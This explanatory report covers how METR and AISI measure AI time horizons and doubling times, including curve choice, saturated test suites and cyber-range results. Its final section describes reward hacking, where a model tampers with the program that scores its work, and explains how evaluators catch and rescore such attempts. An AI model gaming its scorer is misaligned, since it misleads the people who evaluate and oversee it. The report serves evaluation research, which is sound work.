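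Other reasonable choices matter about as much. When METR tried a range of curves, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of two. When METR left out publicly available tasks, the 50% horizon fell to just over seven hours, almost entirely because of a few machine learning research tasks at which this model excels. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR had also made a calculation mistake that flattened every curve slightly, and correcting it in March 2026 lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

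Most of these changes stay within the published confidence intervals, which often run from half to double the central figure, or from 6 to 24 hours for a 12-hour horizon. METR thinks the main source of uncertainty is the choice of tasks rather than the statistics. This is plausible because only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, so the horizon depends a lot on which kinds of task happen to be common at each length.

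Moss (2026) makes a harsher criticism in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, arguing that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long because the method ignores how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. That seems too pessimistic, at least for the tasks in the suite. METR fits its curve to easy and hard tasks together, so differences in difficulty already flatten the curve. One of METR's alternative methods assumes no curve and averages the success rates of tasks of similar length. Across all the alternatives, the 80% horizons of recent models were at most double the standard figure, and none was close to a tenth of it.

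### Common misreadings

One of the measure's inventors wrote in a January 2026 note for METR (2026) that many people overstate its precision and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, but the most common mistake is to think it means an AI can work on its own for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and running all night does not give an agent an eight-hour horizon.

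The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to a project, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a working day's worth of anybody's job. When METR had people fix problems in its own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor eight hours would take the regular staff between about half an hour and an hour and a half. The test tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, and models do worse on messier work. A horizon therefore can't be converted into a percentage of a job, or of all jobs, that AI could take over.

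A time horizon applies only to the kind of work in the test suite, which is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cyber security. METR has found that horizons in other fields have grown similarly but differ greatly in length, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A bill that refers to "AI with an eight-hour time horizon" would need to specify the field, the success rate and the test suite for the phrase to have a definite meaning.

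The 50% is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A business whose task is among those the model always completes will find it far more dependable than 50%, while trying again is unlikely to help a business whose task is among those it always fails.

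### Whether equal multiples are equal steps

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's length makes the task harder for a model by the same amount. If this is right, going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones is as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, since both multiply the length by ten.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced log₂(t) in the formula with a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The curve can rise steeply or level off to fit the data, but it has the same shape for all models. They found that difficulty rises fairly evenly with each doubling of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes, so a typical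 30-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for the models than a typical three-minute one.

Suppose, for example, that each doubling of task length lowers a model's log odds of success by 0.6, as in the earlier example, but by only 0.06 between 2 and 30 minutes. To go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes, the model would need an improvement that raises its success rate on 3-minute tasks from 50% to 55%. To go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, it would need one that raises its success rate on 30-minute tasks from 50% to 88%. Both are tenfold increases in the horizon, but the second requires ten times as much improvement in log odds.

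When Nguyen and Fithian fitted the more flexible formula to some of the tasks and used it to predict results on the others, it also did better than a version of METR's formula on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4, and some of these models' horizons moved outside METR's confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are almost the same. The finding therefore casts doubt on how many times longer the horizon became in 2023 and 2024, but much less on the horizons of recent models.

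Their other main result is more favourable to METR. The formula also gives each model an ability score, the α in the equation, which does not depend on converting difficulty back into minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian stretched and shifted these scores to fit METR's chart, they reproduced METR's horizons almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996 (1 is a perfect match). The rescaled scores were visibly closer to METR's chart than the improved horizons.

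This happens because a model's ability score depends on its results on all the tasks, and the flat stretch covers only some of them. METR's straight-line assumption is wrong for that stretch but close enough overall to rank the models and estimate the gaps between them well. The chart is therefore a good record of how fast ability has grown, even where the minutes on its axis are wrong. Legislators can rely on its steady climb more than on an exact horizon in minutes for a GPT-4-generation model.

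Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real software work and that human time means the same thing from one task to the next, so their result cannot show whether the chart measures the right ability. They also warn that the relationship between time and difficulty may change again among tasks longer than METR's current ones. If difficulty levelled off between, say, two-day and two-week tasks, a small improvement in the models could raise the horizon from days to weeks. If difficulty rose unusually steeply there, the horizon would seem to stall while the models kept improving.

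## Estimating how fast the horizon grows

To estimate how fast ability is growing, evaluators plot models' horizons against their release dates and fit a line. The slope of this line gives the doubling time, the figure that officials and journalists quote most. Since March 2025, published doubling times have fallen by about half, partly because progress has sped up and partly because evaluators changed their tasks and the period they measured.

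### From horizons to a doubling time

The fit normally includes only models that had the longest horizon of any tested model when they came out. Like the lines on AISI's charts, it leaves out weaker models released later. Of the 14 models that METR measured on its new task suite in January 2026, 11 met this criterion.

A quantity that keeps doubling makes a steep curve on an ordinary chart, but its logarithm makes a straight line:

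log₂(h) = a + b·d

Here h is the horizon in minutes, d is the release date in months from a chosen starting date, and a is the line's value at that starting date. Each doubling of the horizon adds 1 to log₂(h), so the slope b is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time is 1/b months. A computer finds the a and b that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and each model's log₂(h).

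| Model (invented) | Release (month) | Horizon (minutes) | log₂ of horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 15 | 3.9 |
| Q | 6 | 30 | 4.9 |
| R | 12 | 120 | 6.9 |
| S | 18 | 240 | 7.9 |

The best line through these four models has a slope of 0.233, so the doubling time is 1/0.233, or about 4.3 months.

Over a year, a horizon with a doubling time of T months grows by a factor of 2^(12/T). These are the main published estimates in order:

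| Date of estimate | Source and type of task | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | METR, software | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| November 2025 | AISI, cyber | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| January 2026 | METR, software | 131 days (4.3 months) | 6.9 times |
| February 2026 | AISI, cyber | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| November 2026 | METR, software | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

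These revisions to the doubling time imply much faster growth. Over two years, the horizon grows by a factor of 8 if it doubles every 8 months, 34 if it doubles every 4.7 months, and about 100 if it doubles every 3.6 months.

### What changed in METR's estimates

METR published enough intermediate figures to split its first revision, from seven months to 131 days, into three steps. Taken together, the steps look like a sudden acceleration.

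| Change | Doubling time before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the models released during the rest of 2025 | about 210 days | 196 days |
| Starting in 2023 instead of 2019 | 196 days | 165 days |
| Switching to the new task suite | 165 days | 131 days |

New models account for only about 14 of the 80 days. (METR still rounds 196 days to seven months, though it is closer to six and a half.) The second step reflects a real difference, since horizons grew faster after 2023 than before, but this was already true of the old data.

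The third step comes mostly from the change in tasks. On the new suite, the horizons of the GPT-4 models fell and those of recent models rose, which made the trend line steeper. METR also moved to different evaluation software and measured fewer models, but it attributes little of the change in horizons to the software. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The figures of 165 and 131 days therefore measure growth on somewhat different sets of tasks, so the second is not exactly a correction of the first.

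Over the longer period, the new suite does not change the estimated doubling time. METR had not rerun the models from before 2023, so it combined their old horizons with the new ones for later models, and the result was still 196 days. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, which is about 13 doublings. Moving a few models up or down by one doubling hardly changes the slope of a trend line that long, but it changes the slope of a line that starts in 2023 a good deal.

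In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days. Both the models and the tasks had changed again. Newsroom America reports that METR had added more open-ended tasks and much longer ones. The new figure is within the confidence interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for models since 2023, so it is compatible with no change of pace.

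The November figure looks like an acceleration compared with 131 days, but a slowdown compared with the 89-day doubling time that METR's January post also gave for models since 2024.

Press coverage can easily blur these distinctions. In covering the November update, Newsroom America reported that the original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original 2025 estimate was seven months, and four months is close to the later estimate for models since 2023. A reader who relied on that report would conclude that the pace had barely changed since the measure began.

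### What changed in AISI's estimates

AISI made its 4.7-month estimate internally in February 2026 and published it in May. The success rate cannot explain the fall from eight months, because the November estimate was the same at 50% and 80%. AISI fitted the February line only to models released since late 2024, when companies began releasing reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

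The later start probably explains much of the revision. Suppose the November line covered two years, or three doublings at eight months each. For the average doubling time over 27 months to fall to 4.7 months, the horizon would have had to double almost three more times in the three months to February. A few new models are unlikely to have caused that. AISI had also been replacing estimates of task length with measured times, which could have moved the slope in either direction. It has not published a breakdown like METR's.

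AISI also calculated a doubling time for software tasks from METR's 80% horizons, using models from OpenAI's o1-preview onwards. The result was 4.2 months, close to AISI's own 4.7 months for cyber tasks. The agreement is useful because the two organisations wrote most of their tasks separately, but they tested many of the same models with the same basic method.

AISI's 4.2 months and METR's 89 days (2.9 months) are both doubling times for METR's horizons over roughly the same period. AISI's estimate uses horizons at an 80% success rate and starts in late 2024, while METR's uses a 50% success rate and starts at the beginning of 2024. They also cover slightly different sets of models. Readers can't tell which estimate a quoted doubling time refers to without the start date and success rate.

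### Testing the growth rate

A simple test is to refit the line with each model left out in turn. In the invented series above, the doubling time stays between 4.0 and 4.4 months whichever model is left out. When AISI did this with the models before Claude Mythos Preview, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months (7.6-fold to 5.3-fold growth a year), so no single model was responsible for the fast growth.

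This test cannot detect a problem that affects the whole series. AISI later found that raising its token cap made the recent cyber trend about 60% steeper, a much larger change than removing any one model produced.

On METR's figures, the pace has not been constant. The doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. Estimates over very short periods are unreliable, though. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. A few months later, METR's old task suite gave 109 days for the two years together, which is shorter than either estimate.

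A single model's result can substantially change the growth rate estimated over a short period. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on all of METR's tasks but only about 7 hours on the private ones, a difference of roughly 0.7 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, the horizon doubles 8.4 times in three years, so losing 0.7 doublings at the end would lengthen the estimated doubling time by about 10%. Over one year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times, and the same loss would lengthen the estimate by more than a third. Evaluators have to choose between a long period, which averages over different eras, and a short one, in which one unusual result can look like a change in the growth rate.

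METR uses resampling to test how much its estimate depends on the choice of tasks. It draws a new suite at random from the existing task families, tasks and attempts, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates every horizon and the slope, and repeats the process many times. For models since 2023, this gave an interval for the doubling time of 129 to 211 days on the old suite and 107 to 161 days on the new one. METR points out that the overlap between these intervals is less reassuring than it looks, because they show how much the estimate might vary with entirely different tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks.

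*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) fitted a line to METR's 80% horizons from February 2019 to November 2025 and found a doubling time of 6.8 months, with an interval of 6.0 to 7.8. That interval reflects only the uncertainty in the fitted slope, which depends on how far the models lie from the line. It would be just as narrow if the tasks exaggerated growth smoothly for every model.

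The doubling time of 6.8 months at 80% success is close to the 196 days, or 6.4 months, that METR found at 50%. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems because the two horizons are not independent. METR explained in January 2026 that it calculates both from one curve with only two adjustable numbers. A model that gets better at very long tasks can even get a shorter 80% horizon, because its extra successes flatten the curve.

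### Errors in the human times

Horizons also depend on how long METR thinks each task takes a person. METR treats each human time as exact, even if it comes from one or two people or from an estimate. ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis included the uncertainty in these times when estimating the doubling time, which changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizon estimates themselves were much less certain. Their confidence intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

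Both results can be true because the trend is plotted on a logarithmic scale. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as its label, log₂(h) rises by 1.2 for every model, which moves the whole line up without changing its slope. The error still shifts the date when models will reach a given horizon by 1.2 doubling times, which is more than eight months at METR's original rate and a little over four months at the latest one.

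An error that grows with task length changes the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which cannot be tested with the public data. These people would have finished the long tasks sooner than the people who did the easier tasks would have, so METR's time estimates for the long tasks would be too short. The newest models would then look less capable than they are, and growth would have been faster than METR's figures suggest. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check.

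METR, however, is concerned that it has overestimated the length of its longest tasks, which would make the measured growth too fast. Its rough correction of 30% is about half a doubling. Lowering the end of a three-year trend by that much would lengthen a doubling time of 131 days to about 140. A 60% cut, the largest METR could not rule out, would lengthen it to about 155 days. In both cases, the horizon would still grow at least fivefold in a year.

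### Whether growth is exponential

A doubling time assumes that the line on the logarithmic chart is straight. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been steady, and they point out that release dates play no part in calculating the horizons, so METR observed the steady growth rather than assuming it. But a slightly curved line may fit a handful of models over a few years just as well.

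The table below shows why this matters. All three invented curves start at the same point two years ago and reach one hour today.

| Time | Steady doubling every 4 months | Speeding up | Slowing down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years ago | 56 seconds | 56 seconds | 56 seconds |
| 1 year ago | 7.5 minutes | 6.1 minutes | 9.2 minutes |
| Today | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| In 1 year | 8 hours | 15 hours | 4.3 hours |
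| In 2 years | 64 hours | 338 hours | 12 hours |

For past dates, the curves differ from steady growth by at most about 23%. That is far less than the usual uncertainty in a single horizon, so even data from a fair number of models might not show which curve is right. But two years from now, the horizon on the fastest curve is 28 times the horizon on the slowest.

Moss made this objection with real data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. The analysis fitted four shapes to METR's results: steady exponential growth, two curves that can accelerate, and an S-shaped curve that levels off. They described the existing results about equally well. On the exponential curve, the doubling time was 4.3 months (3.7 to 5.1), almost the same as METR's, but the forecasts were far apart:

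| Curve | Horizon reaches one month | Horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Accelerating (quadratic) | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Accelerating (power law) | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

(A horizon of 125 years means a project that would take one expert that long, which in practice would be the work of a large organisation.)

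On its time horizons page, METR says it compared several curves in its 2025 paper. For models from 2019 to March 2025, exponential growth fitted much better than either linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a fixed date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data can produce very different estimates of its ceiling.

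A METR researcher replied to Moss that the results go back to 2019 and that most of the alternatives would probably fit the early years badly. The researcher guessed that steady growth and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the curves to all the data and still found no curve that clearly fit best. Including the early models added a visible kink, which no smooth curve fit well.

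METR has the stronger case against the alternatives that differ most from exponential growth. The horizon does not grow by a fixed number of minutes each year, and nothing in the results points to an imminent ceiling. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date and found that the data could not determine that date. But METR's comparison does not rule out mild acceleration, and its doubling times for different start dates are hard to reconcile with one constant rate since 2019. The difficulty of estimating a ceiling is a good reason not to forecast one, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

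The doubling time is therefore a good summary of the recent past. Extending it by several years relies on an assumption about the curve that the measurements cannot yet confirm, and Moss says the choice of curve depends mostly on prior beliefs.

### When a jump becomes a trend

The dispute matters in practice whenever a new model scores far above the trend line. The high score may be luck, a one-off jump after which growth continues at the old pace from a higher level, or the first sign of faster growth.

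Suppose a fifth model, T, joins the invented series in month 21 with a measured horizon of 16 hours. The line fitted to the first four models gives 7 hours for that month. Including T shortens the doubling time from 4.3 months to 3.7, which a newspaper could report as an acceleration. But a true horizon of 8 hours would be well within the usual margin of error, and it would put the doubling time at 4.2 months, almost the same as before.

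METR faced a similar case in February 2026. In mid-January, Cotra, who now works at METR, had forecast a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by December. Cotra chose a somewhat higher figure because growth might have sped up recently. Within weeks of the forecast, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, two and a half months after the previous record-holder.

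Taken at face value, these two models imply a doubling time of about two months. But the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The low end would mean no progress since the previous model, and the high end would mean the horizon had doubled every three weeks. The 131-day trend predicted about 8 hours, which is within the interval. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, METR's David Rein stressed that the measurement was extremely noisy. The newsletter concluded that nobody could yet tell whether the acceleration was real.

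Cotra still had good reason to call the January forecast much too conservative. The 131-day doubling time METR published later that month would have implied a time horizon of more than 40 hours by the end of 2026, roughly the top of the range Cotra had thought likely. Cotra had given too much weight to growth before 2023, which contributed more to the error than one surprising model did.

AISI had the same problem in May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both scored well above its trend line, which had a doubling time of 4.7 months. It declined to say whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. That was the right decision given the evidence it had. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of the longest tasks, and GPT-5.5 did so on five of them, so the tests could show that the models were above the line but not how far above. Two models released close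 together also provide very little evidence about the slope. Adding Mythos Preview to METR's software data only shortened AISI's estimate of the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0.

Later models can show whether a result above the trend line was a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. After a one-off jump, they should stay about as far above the old line as the first model. If growth has sped up, the gap should keep widening. Given the usual margins of error, telling the two apart takes several models and tasks hard enough for them to fail. It also helps if the same change appears on another organisation's tasks.

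A jump in capability and a change of pace can happen together. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew a METR chart of Anthropic models' scores on a capability index, a single number estimated from many benchmarks. The points fitted a jump at the first Mythos model quite well if the slope afterwards was also 1.63 times as steep as before. A single straight line through the same points would mix the jump with the change of pace and overstate how fast the later models were improving.

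In May, AISI left open whether the two models had started a new trend on cyber tasks, and the question is still unresolved. In its summer study, AISI compared the slopes at two token budgets but did not answer it. The two newer models that completed AISI's hardest cyber range in December are clear evidence of further progress, but that result does not give a doubling time.

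## Replacing tests that models have outgrown

To estimate a growth rate, evaluators need tests that can distinguish a new model from the one before it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark can do this only for models that score near the middle of its scale. Models now pass the middle so quickly that METR has changed its task suite twice since March 2025, and AISI has had to build harder cyber ranges. Each change allows evaluators to keep measuring progress but makes the newest models harder to compare with older ones.

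### Why the upper limit runs away

Evaluators can measure a model's 50% time horizon only if the model fails some tasks. If it solves nearly all the longest ones, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than any in the suite, and evaluators can tell little from the results about how much longer.

A simplified example shows how suddenly the estimate breaks down. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are six that take ten hours each, a model always solves or always fails any given task, and each doubling of task length lowers the log odds of success by 0.6. The number of these six tasks the model solves gives a range for its true success rate on ten-hour tasks in general, with a 5% risk of error at each end. The assumed link between task length and success then converts that range into a range for the horizon.

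| Ten-hour tasks solved | True success rate on such tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 6 | 15% to 85% | 1.4 to 72 hours |
| 5 of 6 | 42% to 99% | 7 to 2,400 hours |
| 6 of 6 | 61% to 100% | 17 hours to no upper limit |

A real calculation also uses the shorter tasks and has to estimate the slope of the curve, so its numbers would differ, but the upper limit grows rapidly in the same way. Claude Opus 4.6 was at an early stage of this. Its estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the upper limit was 5.5 times the estimate, while the estimate was only 2.3 times the lower limit. Cotra attributes the width of that interval to METR's suite being nearly saturated.

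Saturation adds uncertainty only to the recent end of a chart, where a legislator would look to see whether the pace of progress is changing. The older part is unaffected because models from 2023 still fail plenty of tasks.

Even a saturated suite can show a minimum pace of progress. If a well-measured model has a horizon of 6 hours and a model released six months later solves all six tasks in the example, the second model's horizon is at least 17 hours. That is at least 1.5 doublings in six months, so the doubling time is at most about four months. It could be far shorter, but a minimum pace is still useful to a minister, and evaluators would do better to publish it than to leave the model off the chart.

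### Two suites that ran out in 2026

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. METR introduced a suite with more long tasks in January 2026, but models outgrew it in a little over three months. The warning about measurements above 16 hours came on 8 May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

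Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that the chart ends with that model. METR's list of recent models without a horizon included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3. Saturation may not be the only reason for the gap, since METR also skips models when it lacks capacity. Anyone who relied on the chart to judge the current pace had no new data point for about half a year.

AISI's cyber suite became too easy to measure the limits of the strongest models the same month, when Claude Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt, even under the token cap. GPT-5.5 fell short on only one of them, which it solved on every attempt once AISI removed the cap. AISI had only a few human timings for these six tasks, so even the minimum time horizon they imply is somewhat uncertain.

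### METR's longer suite

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on much longer tasks, concentrating on abilities that could speed up AI research. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

A work week, about 40 hours, is close to what METR's earlier results implied. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. If the best horizon had doubled every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, it would have reached about 37 hours a year later. The agreement is mildly reassuring, since the new tasks could have produced a very different figure.

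The human completion times are the least reliable part of the measurement. In METR's previous suite, 29% of the tasks had no valid human timing and relied on an expert's estimate. Faisal reports that the times in the new suite are mostly estimates. If these are too high by as much as METR suspected for the longest tasks in the previous suite, the 40-hour horizon would be about 28 hours, a difference of less than two months of progress at the latest pace.

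METR has good reason to rely on estimates. Having three people each attempt thirty 40-hour tasks would take 3,600 hours, more than the 2,529 hours behind the whole original suite, and many of those attempts would fail. According to the forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, cost about $100,000 to make. The post argues that benchmarks become more expensive to create as models improve.

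Evaluators can check part of the result without timing anyone. Nguyen and Fithian recommend that whenever a suite adds longer tasks, evaluators plot each task's human time against its difficulty for AI, which they estimate from the models' successes and failures. If difficulty stops rising with human time beyond, say, 20 hours, a jump in the horizon from 20 to 40 hours means little. Evaluators have to make the plot before the new suite saturates, because it requires models that fail some of the long tasks.

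### Tasks that need judgment

A program could check the answers to nearly all of METR's earlier tasks, so AI companies can train models on similar tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Rapid progress on these tasks may therefore not carry over to work where success is hard to define or slow to appear, such as choosing a research direction.

METR added some tasks of this second kind in November. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

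Models are nevertheless getting better at designing evaluations. METR described their work a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and now describes Claude Opus 5.5's as "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with none of the designs being useful, unless the bar is lower than the standard METR's staff would apply to a test they meant to run.

Two verdicts on a verbal scale show the direction of change but aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR has only a few tasks of this kind. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish. A law about AI systems that give advice or set priorities therefore can't rely on METR's 3.6-month doubling time.

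METR could still use human verdicts to track a trend if it kept the old designs. Each year, the same researchers could grade old and new designs together without knowing which model wrote them. Any change in their standards would then affect both sets equally.

### Cyber ranges as a second route

AISI can measure progress on its cyber ranges without human timings by counting the steps of an attack each model completes. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI plots average steps completed against tokens used, so an improvement from 10 steps to 20 is visible even if no model finishes. The steps are not equally hard, however, so a model that completes 20 is not necessarily twice as capable as one that completes 10.

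In both ranges AISI used in May, models started with access AISI had given them and attacked a small network with no active defenders. Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and a newer version of it was the first to complete Cooling Tower. AISI then built harder ranges, and Zero Energy is the hardest to date.

| Range | Simulated network | Models that solved it |
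|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weakly defended, with a planted way in | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (6 of 10 attempts); GPT-5.5 (3 of 10) |
| Cooling Tower | Undefended, with a planted way in | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (3 of 10) |
| Zero Energy | Hardened, with no planted way in | GPT-6 Astra (11 of 11 completed); GPT-6.2 Astra (12 of 12) |

On The Last Ones, one model succeeded six times and the other three. That gap is weak evidence by itself of a difference in ability, because two equally able models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But neither model scored near the top or bottom of the scale, so the test could still detect an improvement.

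Zero Energy never reached that stage. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, but both Astra models then succeeded in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last a lot longer.

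The result is strong evidence for a pass-fail decision. AISI says the result supports OpenAI's view that both models have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber ability. The success rates are less useful for tracking trends, because a zero followed by two perfect scores cannot show how much better GPT-6.2 Astra is than GPT-6 Astra.

The two models do differ in time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The newer model was nearly three times as fast and cost about 60% less. The "five hours" in press headlines refers to the fastest of the newer model's 12 runs, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. The median is a better guide for a legislator who wants to know what an attack typically costs.

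These measures also have flaws. OpenAI can change its prices without changing the model, and running time depends partly on the company's hardware. AISI switched off the models' safeguards and included no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. If AISI corrects the error, later models will face a harder test, and it will need to retest the Astra models to keep the comparison fair.

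### What each remedy costs

The main advantage of adding longer tasks is that the unit of measurement stays the same, but this approach cannot work for long at the present pace. If the best horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 4,000 hours in two years, or roughly two years of full-time work by one expert. People could not finish timing tasks that long before models outgrew them. New tasks can also change the measured growth rate, as METR's did in January.

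Evaluators could instead raise the success rate they require. In METR's original study, the 50% and 80% horizons are 2 to 2.6 doublings apart, so at 131 days per doubling, switching to the 80% horizon would extend a suite's life by roughly 9 to 11 months. This takes little work and keeps results largely comparable, because evaluators can calculate the 80% horizon for older models from existing records of their attempts. However, AISI was already using an 80% threshold when models outgrew its suite, so this method can extend a suite's life only once.

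Limiting the model's resources also keeps old tasks difficult, as AISI's token cap did for its cyber suite, but it understates recent growth.

Better statistics can get a little more information out of existing tests. METR's standard method estimates a separate slope for each model's success curve, and a model that almost never fails provides little information about its slope. In a variant that METR tried, all models share one slope, so results from older models, which fail more often, help estimate the curves of the newest ones. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version predicted results better than the standard method on 11 of 12 measures. Evaluators can recalculate the whole series this way without any new runs. But if a model solves every task, a shared slope still can't provide an upper limit.

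The most drastic remedy is to change the measure. Evaluators can track the cost of a successful attempt, as AISI's results for Zero Energy now allow, or combine many benchmarks into a capability index, the solution Ho and colleagues prefer. Both can still show progress after success rates on a single test reach 100%. But a fall in cost from $429 to $168 does not convert into a longer horizon, so a new measure needs its own history of results before it can show whether the pace of progress has changed.

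### Joining the old series to the new

If evaluators ran the same models on both suites and every horizon came out 20% longer on the new one, they could multiply all the old figures by 1.2 and continue the line. METR's change of suite in January 2026 was less convenient. These are the shifts for four of the models it ran on both, calculated from their horizons and expressed in doublings:

| Model | Shift on the new suite |
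|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | −1.2 doublings |
| o3 | +0.4 doublings |
| GPT-5 | +0.6 doublings |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.1 doublings |

The two suites are not interchangeable, even though the average shift in horizon between them is almost exactly zero. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. That is a fair test of each horizon on its own, but shifts within those intervals can still change the slope of the trend if they go in opposite directions at its two ends.

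The models run on both suites must therefore range from weak to strong, and each must pass some tasks and fail others on both. A model that solves every task on the old suite gives only a minimum for its ability there, and one that fails every task on the new suite gives only a maximum. Zero Energy can't yet be linked to the earlier ranges this way, because all three models AISI reported on either failed every attempt or succeeded in every completed run. Running Claude Mythos Preview on it might provide a link. AISI expects to test other companies' models.

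Old models also become unavailable. METR re-measured only 14 of the 33 models from its original series, partly because companies had withdrawn some and the oldest needed substantial changes to the scaffold. It also skipped models that were well behind the frontier when they were released. Evaluators who wait until models solve nearly every task in a suite may no longer be able to run the older models they need to connect its results to those of the next suite. It is safest to run both suites while the old one still measures differences between new models.

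AISI said in May that it was adding active defenders to its ranges, and this could let it create a link more easily. If it runs the same model on the same network with and without defenders, any large difference in the success rate must come from the defence, whereas on a completely new network other changes could also explain the difference.

### Removing false successes

A model is reward hacking when it succeeds by exploiting the scoring, for example by altering the program that marks its work. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers then decide whether to rescore them.

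These checks matter more as models solve more of a suite, because the estimate then depends on a handful of long tasks. In the example with six ten-hour tasks, suppose a model legitimately solves five and gets credit for the sixth by tampering with the scorer. That false success raises its minimum horizon from 7 hours to 17 and removes the upper limit. A false success on a one-minute task would hardly change the estimate, since a strong model would almost certainly have solved the task anyway.

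Counting every hack as a failure can understate a model's ability, because a model that found a shortcut might have been able to do the task without it. Publishing the horizon both ways, with hacks counted as failures and as successes, would show readers how much the result depends on that choice. If reviewers get better at catching hacks, they also need to recheck older models' recorded attempts, or newer models will look worse only because reviewers examined them more closely.

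A cyber range makes it harder to decide which attacks count, because finding a route that nobody planned is part of the ability AISI wants to measure. In Zero Energy, AISI had not deliberately planted any of the successful routes. Reviewers therefore have to separate attacks on the simulated network, which count, from attacks on the software that runs the test, which do not.

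## Checking the trend against real work

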